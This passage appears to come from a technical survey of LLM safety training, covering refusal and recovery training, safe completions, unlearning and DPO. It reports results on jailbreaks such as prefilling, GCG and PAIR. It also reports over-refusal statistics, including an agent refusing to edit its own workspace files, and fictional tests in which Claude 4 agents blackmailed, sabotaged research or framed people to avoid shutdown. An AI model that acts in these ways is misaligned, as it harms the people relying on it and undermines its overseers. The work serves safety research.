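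*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal state separates harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is hard to find in the tokens of the answer itself, but it is clear if the researcher inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. A model can therefore continue a harmful answer even when its internal state distinguishes that answer from a harmless one, because training has linked that information to refusing only at the start of a reply.

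### Training a model to recover

Qi and colleagues' remedy keeps the promotion objective and changes where the refusal begins. They took a harmful request $x$, the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$, and a refusal $r$, and minimised

$$-\log p(r \mid x, h_1, \dots, h_k)$$

Half the time $k$ was zero, which is ordinary refusal training. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. When $k$ is above zero, the text breaks off a harmful answer mid-sentence to refuse, unlike anything a person would normally write. The loss ignores the tokens of the harmful answer $h$ that come before the refusal, so it doesn't teach the model to produce them. The training data contained only 256 such examples, plus harmless instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers to preserve its general ability.

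| Test on Llama 2 7B Chat | ASR before | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, 330 requests above | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, 330 requests above | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, and the KL divergence rose on later tokens, as intended. The effect also carried over to attacks that the training didn't imitate, though less completely. Prefilled harmful text was exactly what the model had practised recovering from, and there the attack nearly stopped working. Against GCG, almost a fifth of attacks still succeeded, and a model with this kind of training did poorly in Beyer and colleagues' fifty-reply test. Retraining on harmful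 data could still undo the protection too. (DOOR, a preference method, later built recovery examples into its own loss.)

Because safety depends so heavily on the opening, protecting the opening helps against retraining. Qi and colleagues designed a fine-tuning loss that multiplies the ordinary gradient on each token by $2\sigma(\beta_t \Delta_t)$, where $\Delta_t$ is the token's log-probability under the original safety-trained model minus its current log-probability. The weight starts at 1 and fades as the token becomes more probable than it was originally, whereas the weight in NPO fades as an answer becomes less probable. They made it fade quickly for the first five tokens and slowly for the rest. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples then produced an ASR of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary fine-tuning. The model still learned harmless tasks nearly as well, although its accuracy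 on grade-school arithmetic was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. Only the company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose this loss, so it offers no protection once the weights are public.

Newer training methods still have trouble affecting tokens deep into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly DPO suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. A version of DPO that trains in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard DPO. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 for the staged version and 3.3 for standard DPO.

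### Over-refusal

Over-refusal is the typical failure of promoting one fixed answer. Because the refusal is the same for every request, the model only needs to learn when to give it, and it can use any feature that separates harmful from harmless requests in the training data. It then also refuses harmless requests that have that feature, as happened with "I don't know" in the unlearning experiment.

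Recent models have largely overcome over-refusal on the older tests, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes as close to saturated. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 has among the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. The failure persists in specialised work. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research requests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused the harmless requests 91.7% of the time, though there were only twelve, each repeated five times. Over all the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 80.6%, while Mistral Large 3 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused 0.6%. One change in how the requests were framed raised Nova Pro's rate to 86.7%, which suggests that its refusals did not closely track how dangerous the answer would be.

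Over-refusal also disrupts work that involves no sensitive subject. According to *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, Opus 4.7 sometimes misclassified files in its own workspace as suspicious third-party code and refused to edit them, which ended the task.

Filters around the model also affect current refusal rates. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Vals AI found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions for Claude Fable 5, the version of Anthropic's model with extra safeguards for those fields. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor says the filters still block some harmless uses out of caution. The same model without those safeguards, Mythos 5.1, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.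 We would expect this trade-off if training had made the model more willing to answer without making it better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but the card's summary doesn't establish the cause.

### Promoting the most helpful safe answer

A developer can avoid some of this by promoting an answer that depends on the request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes how OpenAI did so for GPT-5. In the supervised stage, a model reads the safety policy and writes an answer in one of three modes: a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, or a refusal with a reason and alternatives. Training then removes the policy from the prompt and keeps the answer. In the reinforcement-learning stage, each reply gets a reward of

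$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is its helpfulness and $s$ its safety, both between 0 and 1. A reply counts as helpful if it does the task or if it offers useful alternatives.

Suppose a fully detailed dangerous answer has $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, a bare refusal has $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, and a refusal with good alternatives has $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$. Multiplying $h$ by $s$ gives rewards of 0, 0.1 and 0.6. The bare refusal is safe but earns little reward, so the model gains by offering good alternatives. The drawback of multiplying is that a reply that violates the policy slightly, with $h = 0.9$ and $s = 0.7$, gets 0.63, which is more than the refusal with good alternatives.

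The reward also penalises unsafe replies, so this training suppresses unwanted outputs as well as promoting wanted ones. It differs from refusal training in that the grader judges the answer instead of the request. When asked the engineering-style question that o3 had answered in full, GPT-5 withheld the operational details and offered a checklist of questions for the equipment's supplier.

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues tested the method by comparing two pairs of models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The models in the first pair had the same architecture and amount of safety training, but one was trained with the method and the other was trained to refuse. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. In the first pair, the model trained with the method was safer than the refusal-trained one on *dual-use* requests, where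 the purpose is unclear, and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 on malicious ones. Human reviewers, who didn't see OpenAI's policy, also compared replies to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

| Human ratings | Replies rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
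| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3, refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, safe completions | 90% | 56% |

(The helpfulness figures leave out ties.)

The new models' unsafe replies were usually less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. This is consistent with the aim of promoting partial answers, since a misjudged partial answer reveals less than full compliance.

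The automatic helpfulness scores are less convincing. On malicious requests the controlled model gained more than a point on a scale of 1 to 4, but the scale gives any bare refusal the lowest score, so a model can gain a point just by adding safety advice to its refusals. The human ratings don't have this rule. The controlled model also became slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. The researchers think these extra failures were mostly mild, which would fit the weakness of multiplying the two scores.

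OpenAI still uses the approach, and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety results under the heading "Safe Completions". *ALTSTEER* (2026) is more conservative. It keeps the boundary between answering and refusing but steers refusals toward explanations and alternatives.

### Promoting reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a different kind of wanted behaviour. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models, working as agents, sometimes took seriously harmful actions to reach a goal or avoid a shutdown. The main measure was how often a model did this, averaged over three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

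The researchers generated thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, had Claude respond, and trained on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. They then generated new responses with an instruction to think carefully about ethics, and deleted the instruction before training. Claude behaved well in both sets of responses, but in the second it usually explained why.

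They also built a "difficult advice" dataset in which the user faces the dilemma. For example, a user might be tempted to get around some oversight for a reasonable purpose, and Claude gives thoughtful advice in line with its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. Claude only talked with the user in these conversations and took no actions.

| Training examples | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
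|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Close to the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Close to the test, with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Close to the test, with reasons | 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 0–1% |
| Difficult advice, without the final rewrite | | 19% |

The last row is the most informative. In the full method, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the advice examples had almost no effect. Choosing situations unlike the test therefore didn't help on its own, and the content of the promoted answers made the difference.

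However, the examples close to the test didn't improve results on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers many kinds of misbehaviour. This was apparently true even of the 85-million-token version, which had nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the three scenarios. The model trained on difficult advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour. Training close to the test can therefore be worse than inefficient, because misbehaviour stops showing up on the test while most of the problem remains.

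Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, compared with blackmail rates of up to 96% for Opus 4. But the developers trained Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 on cases close to that test, so their scores may not reflect how they behave in other situations. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

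The researchers also tried promoting a description of good character by training a model, before its chat training, on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. (The starting rate is higher than 22% because it covers only blackmail, in a less fully trained model.) The stories weren't about blackmail, and many showed a character patiently handling ordinary difficult conversations. Models also learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from the same information in question-and-answer form. The advantage lasted through later reinforcement learning, which improved the models further.

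These experiments all compare different kinds of promoted data. Some runs used reinforcement learning, which can lower the probability of low-scoring behaviour, but no run trained directly against examples of blackmail or sabotage. The study is good evidence that promoting reasons works better than promoting good conduct alone, but it doesn't show that promotion works better than suppression. One company ran the experiments, mostly on its own small and medium-sized models, and the researchers say they don't fully understand why the documents work.

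### Does promotion generalise because it says what to do?

The argument for promotion is that a model trained to give a wanted answer can also give it in new situations, whereas training only against unwanted outputs doesn't teach the model what to produce instead. The counterargument is that a wanted answer helps only if the model can identify the situations that call for it.

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation of the original failure supports the reply. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools, and its good behaviour didn't carry over to work as an agent. They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They also added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to the safety-training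 conversations. The tools were of no use for the requests, and the users' messages stayed the same, but the model improved faster on the agent tests. This suggests that the original training had tied good behaviour to conversations that looked like ordinary chats.

The difficult-advice result is harder to explain with this reply, because the training situations look so unlike the test. If the model detected an ethical dilemma in both, the training must have taught it to detect dilemmas at that level of generality, which training on the unrewritten answers to similar situations did not do. Plausibly, the promoted answer determines which information the model has to use. It can predict "I cannot" from a few alarming words, but it needs the details of the case to predict an explanation of who would be harmed and which rule the plan would break.

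Current refusals seem to depend on more than the subject. In the door-in-the-face study, the researcher rewrote 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, as requests to explain the same topic. The models then complied every time for 263 of them. But refusals in the same study also depended heavily on context. Opus 5 answered 29.3% of a set of questions asking it to name the worst offender in some class of institutions. That rose to 65.8% when it had just refused a more extreme version of the same question, and fell to 10.8% after a harmless factual question on the same topic. The final question was identical each time, so whether the model answered didn't depend only on what the answer would reveal.

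## Training a model away from harmful answers

Gradient ascent can make a model forget something, but the success doesn't last. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed NPO, showed this on TOFU, the benchmark of 200 invented authors. They took a Llama 2 chat model that had learned about all the authors, trained it to forget some of them, and tracked two scores. *Model utility* combines results on the authors the model should remember, on real authors and on general facts. *Forget quality* measures how closely the model resembles one that was never trained on the forgotten authors, using the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two. They counted a p-value above 0.05, meaning no significant difference, as successful forgetting.

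### How gradient ascent collapses

Under gradient ascent alone, utility quickly dropped to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell, even though the forgotten answers were still becoming less probable. A model that was never trained on facts about an author still gives plausible answers about that author an ordinary probability. Gradient ascent pushes the probability far below that level, until the model produces gibberish about the author and is not much like a model that was never trained on those facts.

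When the model had to forget only two authors, or 40 questions and answers, forget quality peaked at the sixth training step and then fell steeply. Each step used 32 examples, so by then the model had seen each question about five times. With ten or twenty authors to forget, gradient ascent never reached a forget quality of 0.05. Adding a retain loss didn't prevent the collapse, and in the two-author test it didn't change the step at which forget quality peaked. A trainer could in principle stop at the peak, but its timing varied from case to case, and the researchers found no pattern.

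They attribute the collapse to gradient ascent's steady push on answers that the model has already stopped giving. NPO's push fades, and its forget quality levelled off after several epochs and stayed there until training ended at ten. (The proof that NPO drifts more slowly assumes plain gradient descent. These experiments used AdamW, a standard optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a smaller gradient doesn't always mean a proportionally smaller step.)

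With a retain loss, NPO also reached a forget quality above 0.05 when the researchers tried to make the model forget 10%, 20% and 30% of the authors, which none of the older methods did. At 50%, forget quality fell to about 0.001. Raising the retain loss to five times its usual weight brought forget quality back above 0.05, with utility above 0.55, and a weight of twelve did the same at 90%.

The retain loss improved forgetting as well as retention. In the 10% test, raising its weight from 0 to 2 improved forget quality, but raising it further to 5 made it worse. The researchers suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts, so the model gives incorrect answers in the expected form, much like a model that had never learned the facts.

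### Where NPO damages ordinary text

*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* reports a much worse result for NPO. Training a model for ten epochs to forget ten authors reduced model utility from 0.76 to 0.11. The researchers suspected that this happened because NPO suppresses every word in an unwanted answer, so they had ChatGPT mark the words that carried the unwanted information and applied NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, to about 0.20.

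The unmarked words had also become less probable, although the loss no longer targeted them. This spillover is to be expected, since the same weights produce every word. When the researchers added ordinary training on the unmarked words, utility still declined, but much more slowly.

They trace the remaining damage to the softmax. Training can make a token less probable by lowering its logit or by raising the others, and NPO does both. Their replacement loss compares the unwanted token's logit, rather than its probability, with the same token's logit in the reference model. In the simplified setting where training adjusts logits directly, this lowers one logit and leaves the rest unchanged, so the other tokens share the freed probability in proportion to what they already had, instead of most of it going to the most likely one. Combined with the training on unmarked words, the new loss preserved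 most of the model's utility and was about as effective as NPO at making the model forget.

The damage also depends on how the trainer combines forgetting with retaining. Most methods add the two losses together and take a single step on the total. *DualOptim+* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared this with alternating between the losses. On a Llama 2 model trained to forget 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, alternating raised utility from 57 to 76 out of 100 with the maximum-entropy loss, which spreads probability evenly. Forgetting hardly changed (97.7 and 97.1). When the model was instead trained to answer "I don't know", alternating raised utility from 56 to 74, and forgetting became slightly worse on one measure and slightly better on another.

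Some of the damage that seems to come from the loss itself comes from how training mixes two losses, and it affects promotion as well as suppression. Zhong and colleagues report results consistent with this for NPO.

### Suppressing harmful answers

Forgetting an author is only a partial model of safety training. A fluent wrong answer is a success in unlearning, while a safety trainer usually wants a refusal or some other safe reply. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Unlearning*, a different group from the one that proposed NPO, therefore combined suppression with promotion. Their loss is

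$$L = L_{\text{retain}} + \theta L_{\text{refusal}} + \alpha L_{\text{suppress}}$$

$L_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary training loss on helpful answers to harmless requests, and $L_{\text{refusal}}$ is the loss for refusal training on harmful requests. $L_{\text{suppress}}$ is the NPO loss, up to a constant factor, on harmful answers to those same harmful requests. $\theta$ and $\alpha$ set the weights of the loss terms.

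The training data contained 100 harmful requests and no attack prompts. For each request, a model without safety training wrote 20 harmful answers, and the researchers kept the five whose wording overlapped least. This is a sensible precaution because a model can easily reword an answer it has been trained to suppress. ChatGPT wrote one refusal for each harmful request. The rest of the data consisted of 500 harmless requests with answers.

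The researchers later revised the paper and renamed it *From Theft to Bomb-Making*. For the revision, they trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral 7B, again with 100 harmful requests and no attack prompts, and also tested the models on separate requests. On these, GCG succeeded against Mistral 84% of the time after refusal training and 5% after Safe Unlearning. Prefilling succeeded 85% and 0% of the time, respectively.

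The prefilling result is the more informative of the two because prefilling bypasses the opening of the answer, where refusal training has most of its effect. Suppression lowers the probability of tokens throughout the harmful answer, so it can still work after the opening.

The original experiments used older models and 20 attack prompts, including role-play, requests split into parts and one prompt from a gradient-based search. The table shows results on 100 harmful requests from a source the researchers didn't use in training. The perplexity columns measure how improbable harmful answers to those requests are under the model, so higher values are better. The over-refusal figures come from XSTest.

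| Training | Vicuna: ASR | Perplexity | Over-refusal | Mistral: ASR | Perplexity | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 82.6% | 3.4 | 8.0% | 79.8% | 3.7 | 3.6% |
| Refusal training | 68.6% | 3.8 | 30.0% | 38.5% | 3.2 | 26.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a stopping threshold | 6.1% | 860 million | 32.8% | 11.3% | 120,000 | 18.8% |
| Safe Unlearning | 4.4% | 110,000 | 24.0% | 6.9% | 48 million | 19.6% |

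(Both gradient-ascent and Safe Unlearning runs include the refusal term and the retain loss. The researchers also ran gradient ascent without a threshold, but gave no ASR because the model so often answered attacks with repetitive nonsense.)

Refusal training taught the models to recognise new harmful requests that were plainly worded. With no attack added, the ASR on these requests was 1% for Vicuna and zero for Mistral. But the training hardly changed the probability of the harmful answers themselves, and on Mistral their perplexity even fell slightly, from 3.7 to 3.2. A perplexity of 3.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 0.31, compared with about 0.00000002 for Mistral after Safe Unlearning.

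With 20 harmful requests in training instead of 100, Safe Unlearning still reduced Vicuna's ASR to 7.7%. Llama 2 7B Chat, which Meta trained on roughly 100,000 safety examples, had an ASR of 38.0% on the same test, or 21.9% with an added instruction to be safe. This comparison makes it unlikely that refusal training failed here just because 100 examples were too few, but it doesn't establish that suppression is thousands of times more efficient, because the models and their training histories differ.

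### What the suppression term contributes

Safe Unlearning also promotes refusals and trains on harmless answers, so its results alone don't isolate the effect of suppression. The refusal-training baseline is the same method without the suppression term, and the difference between the two estimates what suppression adds when the other terms are present. In the original tests, this difference was about 64 percentage points of ASR on Vicuna and 32 on Mistral. In the revised tests on Mistral, it was 79 points for GCG and 85 for prefilling.

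Zhang, Yang and colleagues also removed the refusal term and kept the suppression. The model then produced repetitive nonsense. They report no ASR for this version, and one would be hard to interpret, since a judge looking for harmful content would presumably count nonsense as safe. The ablation suggests that suppression alone can remove the harmful answer, but in this setting it didn't leave the model with a usable reply.

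Two other methods in the revised comparison help separate the effects of the terms. RMU trains a model's internal activity on harmful text toward a random direction, and Circuit Breaker trains it away from its original direction. Both methods count as suppression because they disrupt an unwanted answer without specifying another. Neither had a refusal term in these experiments, yet the researchers observed a similar spread to unseen harmful answers. A refusal term therefore seems unnecessary for the generalisation, though it may be needed for a sensible reply.

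However, the refusal-training baseline used no harmful answers, while Safe Unlearning used 500, so part of Safe Unlearning's gain could come from exposure to harmful text rather than from its objective. Qi and colleagues' recovery training, a promotion objective that also used harmful answers, nearly stopped prefilling attacks too, though on a different model and different requests. A fairer comparison would use the same harmful answers for both objectives, training one model to recover from them and another to make them unlikely.

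The results also depend on how strongly training suppresses harmful answers. On Vicuna, suppression was too weak at $\alpha = 0.1$, leaving a much higher ASR, and at 0.7 the model began to repeat itself when attacked. Values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, which is a narrow range even for a loss whose gradient shrinks as those answers become less likely.

Gradient ascent is harder still to control. In one run, the researchers set it to stop when the log-probability of harmful answers fell to −15, but it continued to almost −60. The threshold stops the updates that directly lower an answer's probability, but the probability can keep falling, probably because of the optimiser's momentum and updates on other answers. The additional suppression had no clear benefit. On Vicuna, gradient ascent with a threshold raised the perplexity of harmful answers to thousands of times its level under Safe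 Unlearning, yet had a slightly higher attack success rate.

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment via Constrained Knowledge Unlearning*, limited gradient ascent in another way. They started with Llama 2 7B Chat, which already refused ordinary harmful requests, and trained it on harmful answers with the loss

$$\max(0,\ \lambda + \log p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer. The push disappears once $\log p$ falls below $-\lambda$. They also estimated which weights mattered most for ordinary instructions and froze the top 80% of them in the layers they trained. In the best configuration, resistance to a simplified version of GCG improved more than fourfold, while average accuracy on general tasks fell by about 0.15%. They chose the frozen share and the layers by looking at these same measures, so the result is probably somewhat flattering.

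This training had no separate refusal term, but the model could already refuse. The probability taken from harmful answers could therefore have moved to refusals, as in the squeezing example, where a refusal was already the most likely answer. The threshold and the frozen weights could also explain why the model didn't collapse. Li, Shi and colleagues warn that after unlearning, a model under attack can claim ignorance and then still include usable harmful suggestions.

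### Do harmful answers resemble one another?

Zhang, Yang and colleagues explain their results by noting that an attacker can present a request as a story, a puzzle or a list of fragments, but the harmful instructions that come back are much the same each time. Refusal training links refusal to the appearance of the request, so a disguise can defeat it, whereas suppression acts on the answer. The researchers extend the argument to requests not seen in training, since instructions for different crimes often share steps and stock phrases.

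Their plots of the models' internal states fit this account. Plain harmful requests formed one group, and adding attack prompts moved them into new groups. Harmful answers formed a separate group from harmless ones, even when the requests were quite different. But the harmless answers came from harmless questions, so the separation might reflect subject matter as much as harmfulness. A comparison with harmless answers on the same dangerous subjects would have been a better test.

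The rise in perplexity on unseen harmful answers is also less conclusive than it looks. In the original experiments, the same uncensored model wrote both the training answers and the answers used to measure perplexity, so the trained models may have partly learned to avoid that model's style. ASR doesn't have this problem because it is measured on the attacked model's own answers.

The effect of the training is clearer in individual tokens. In one harmful answer the model had not seen in training, the probability of the word "criminal" fell from 0.51 to about 0.00004. After another unseen harmful request, the probability of "Here", which often introduces a list of steps, was 0.23 before training and less than one in ten billion afterward. When the same model answered a question about business etiquette in Japan, the probability of "Here" fell only from 0.934 to 0.928.

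This complicates the idea that the model has simply lost the harmful knowledge. It can still say "Here", and training has made the word improbable only in certain contexts, so the model must still distinguish harmful cases from harmless ones. If it did so only by the wording of the request, attacks should have defeated suppression about as easily as they defeated refusals. More likely, it relies on the content it is about to produce or has begun to produce.

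Suppression may also have blocked little more than agreeing openings. GCG is a poor test of this because it works by making such an opening likely, which would be hard if training had made all of them extremely improbable. Prefilling is a much better test because it supplies the opening, and its success rate of zero on Mistral is hard to explain if the rest of the answer was still readily available. That zero could mean either that the model recovered with a clear refusal or that it said something useless. In examples from the original experiments, models trained with Safe Unlearning generally replied to attacks fluently.

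If the explanation is right, suppression should work worst where harmful answers have little in common, and the failures fit that pattern. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewords the request, still succeeded fairly often against several of the unlearning methods. It succeeded, for example, with requests for a persuasive article denying the scale of a historical atrocity. Such an article can be written in countless ways, so a few suppressed examples cover very few of them, whereas the steps for building a particular weapon vary much less. The researchers found this pattern by reading the failures, so it supports the explanation less than a prediction made in advance would have.

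They followed it up with 240 requests in 16 categories of risk, taken from a benchmark based on regulations and company policies. They attacked Llama-3.1 with GCG after Safe Unlearning. It did badly in two broad kinds of case:

- Implicit harms, such as sorting people's profiles in a way that produces a biased result. Discrimination, hate speech and harm to children accounted for most of these failures.
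- Requests whose harm depends on purpose or policy, such as building a chemical sprayer, which could be for a garden or for an attack. These included failures involving privacy, violence and sexual content.

Both kinds of request may have no distinctive harmful answer to suppress. A biased ranking looks like any other ranking, and a gardener and an attacker might need the same sprayer. The model therefore has to judge the request and its context, which suppression was meant to avoid. With only 15 requests in each category, the differences between categories are uncertain.

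### Costs and remaining risks

Even when the average ASR is low, the chance that at least one attack works can be high. In the original experiments, the researchers also measured the share of unseen requests that got an unsafe reply to at least one of 21 prompts (the plain request and 20 attacks). After refusal training, this share was 100% for both models. Safe Unlearning reduced it to 45% for Vicuna and 70% for Mistral, still far above the single-attack rates of 4.4% and 6.9%.

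Much of the gap arises because each request faced 20 attacks. If each attack succeeded independently 6.9% of the time, at least one would succeed on about 76% of requests. The researchers note that many of the replies their classifier flagged only expressed agreement and contained no harmful instructions, so the share of requests that yielded something useful to an attacker was probably lower, but they don't give a corrected figure. But attacks with new objectives might succeed more often, as Geisler and colleagues' attack did against circuit breakers.

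The models kept most of their harmless knowledge about dangerous subjects. The researchers wrote 100 harmless questions related to what the models had unlearned, such as how a city's water supply works or what legal uses a VPN has. Llama-3.1 still gave detailed and useful answers to 97% of them, and Mistral to 99%. These results are reassuring about side effects, and they also suggest that the training removed a way of using the knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Researchers have often recovered knowledge that unlearning had suppressed, so a low ASR isn't evidence that the knowledge is gone.

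The clearest drawback in the revised experiments was over-refusal. Llama-3.1 refused 29.6% of harmless XSTest requests after Safe Unlearning, compared with 4.4% after refusal training. In the original experiments, however, both Vicuna and Mistral refused fewer harmless requests after Safe Unlearning than after refusal training. The amount of over-refusal evidently depends on the model and the training mixture, and adding suppression doesn't always increase it.

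Circuit Breaker's over-refusal rate on Llama-3.1 was only 5.2%, so suppression need not make a model refuse harmless requests. Safe Unlearning may be more prone to over-refusal because it both makes certain kinds of answer improbable and promotes a refusal, so a harmless request that resembles a harmful one can trigger that refusal. Circuit Breaker had no refusal term here, so it would be less likely to fail in this way. If it damaged an answer to a harmless request, the reply might be incoherent instead, which a count of refusals would miss.

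## Preference pairs that do both at once

Direct preference optimization (DPO) promotes one answer and suppresses another in a single loss. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, and the loss is

$$-\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

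where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the reference model and $\beta$ is a positive number that the trainer chooses. $\Delta$ measures how much the gap between the two answers has widened since training began. A training step promotes $y^+$ and suppresses $y^-$ with the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the gap grows. In safety training the preferred answer is usually a refusal and the rejected one a harmful answer.

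### A loss that measures only the gap

Suppose the preferred and rejected answers both start with a probability of 0.10. If training raises the preferred answer to 0.90 and lowers the rejected one to 0.009, the preferred answer becomes 100 times as probable as the rejected one. If training instead lowers them to 0.01 and 0.0001, the ratio is still 100 and the loss is the same. But the model then gives some other answer about 99% of the time, and the loss does not depend on what that answer is.

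Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a model minimises the DPO loss, one can shrink the probabilities of all the answers in the training data for a given prompt by the same factor and give the freed probability to any other answers, and the new model will also minimise the loss.

In a toy case from *Rethinking DPO* (2025), DPO drove the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers to zero. A variant that penalises any fall in the preferred answer's probability kept it from falling but didn't raise it. Adding ordinary likelihood training on the preferred answer worked better, as did limiting the influence of the rejected one.

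### Training that made refusals rarer

Likelihood displacement, the fall in the preferred answer's probability during preference training, can be harmless, as when "Yes" loses probability to "yes". In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) showed that the probability can also go to answers with the opposite meaning. Each prompt was a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. After ordinary training on the preferred words, they ran DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers.

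| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes", and variants of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", and variants of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "No", "Never", "Maybe", and variants of "Sure" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |

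(The probabilities show the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.)

The last row has the largest fall and the least harmful result. Displacement was worst when the two words meant nearly the same thing. The fall occurred in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on one word, so the causes earlier researchers had proposed, which were small models, long answers or large numbers of training examples, don't explain it.

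The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most harmful requests, had each model write two answers to every request, and trained that model with DPO to prefer refusals. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drop was similar on held-out requests. The researchers made no attempt to preserve helpfulness, so the common trade-off between refusals and helpfulness can't explain the result.

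This probably happened because DPO was suppressing a refusal most of the time. For more than 70% of the requests in the data, both of the model's answers were refusals, and a separate scoring model chose which one to prefer.

### Why the preferred answer falls

If training could adjust each logit separately, the preferred answer would never become less probable. For a one-token answer, the promotion half is a step of likelihood training and the suppression half is a step of gradient ascent. Together they raise the preferred logit by 1 and lower the rejected logit by 1, while their effects on every other logit cancel. The preferred token's log-probability then rises in proportion to $1 - p^+ + p^-$, which can't be negative.

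Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a model whose internal state for the prompt stays fixed. Ren and Sutherland analysed the squeezing effect in that setting and offered it as the reason preferred answers lose probability. Pushing down an unlikely answer still squeezes most of the others, but the proof shows that, in this setting, promoting the preferred answer always offsets any probability it loses this way.

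In a real model, training changes the internal state too. A model computes the logit of token $z$ as $W_z \cdot h$, where $h$ is its internal state and $W_z$ is a list of numbers belonging to that token. DPO moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$, so it changes the logit of every token in proportion to

$$W_z \cdot (W_{y^+} - W_{y^-})$$

An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Give each word two numbers, the first for agreement and the second for emphasis: $(2, 0)$ for "Yes", $(-2, 0)$ for "No" and $(-3, 1)$ for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction $(1, -1)$. A step of size 1 changes the logits by +2 for "Yes", −2 for "No" and −4 for "Never". If the words started with probabilities of 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05, they end at 0.86, 0.13 and 0.001. "No" has gone from 17 times as probable as "Never" to about 126 times, which is what the loss rewards, but the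 model now says "Yes". Subtracting one vector from the other cancelled most of what the two words had in common, and what remained pointed toward agreement. (A real step also changes the word vectors, in a way that favours the preferred word, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger.)

The OLMo result is hard to reconcile with squeezing as the main cause. Before training, "No" had a probability of 0.85, so squeezing "Never" should have moved probability to "No", but the probability of "No" fell almost to zero.

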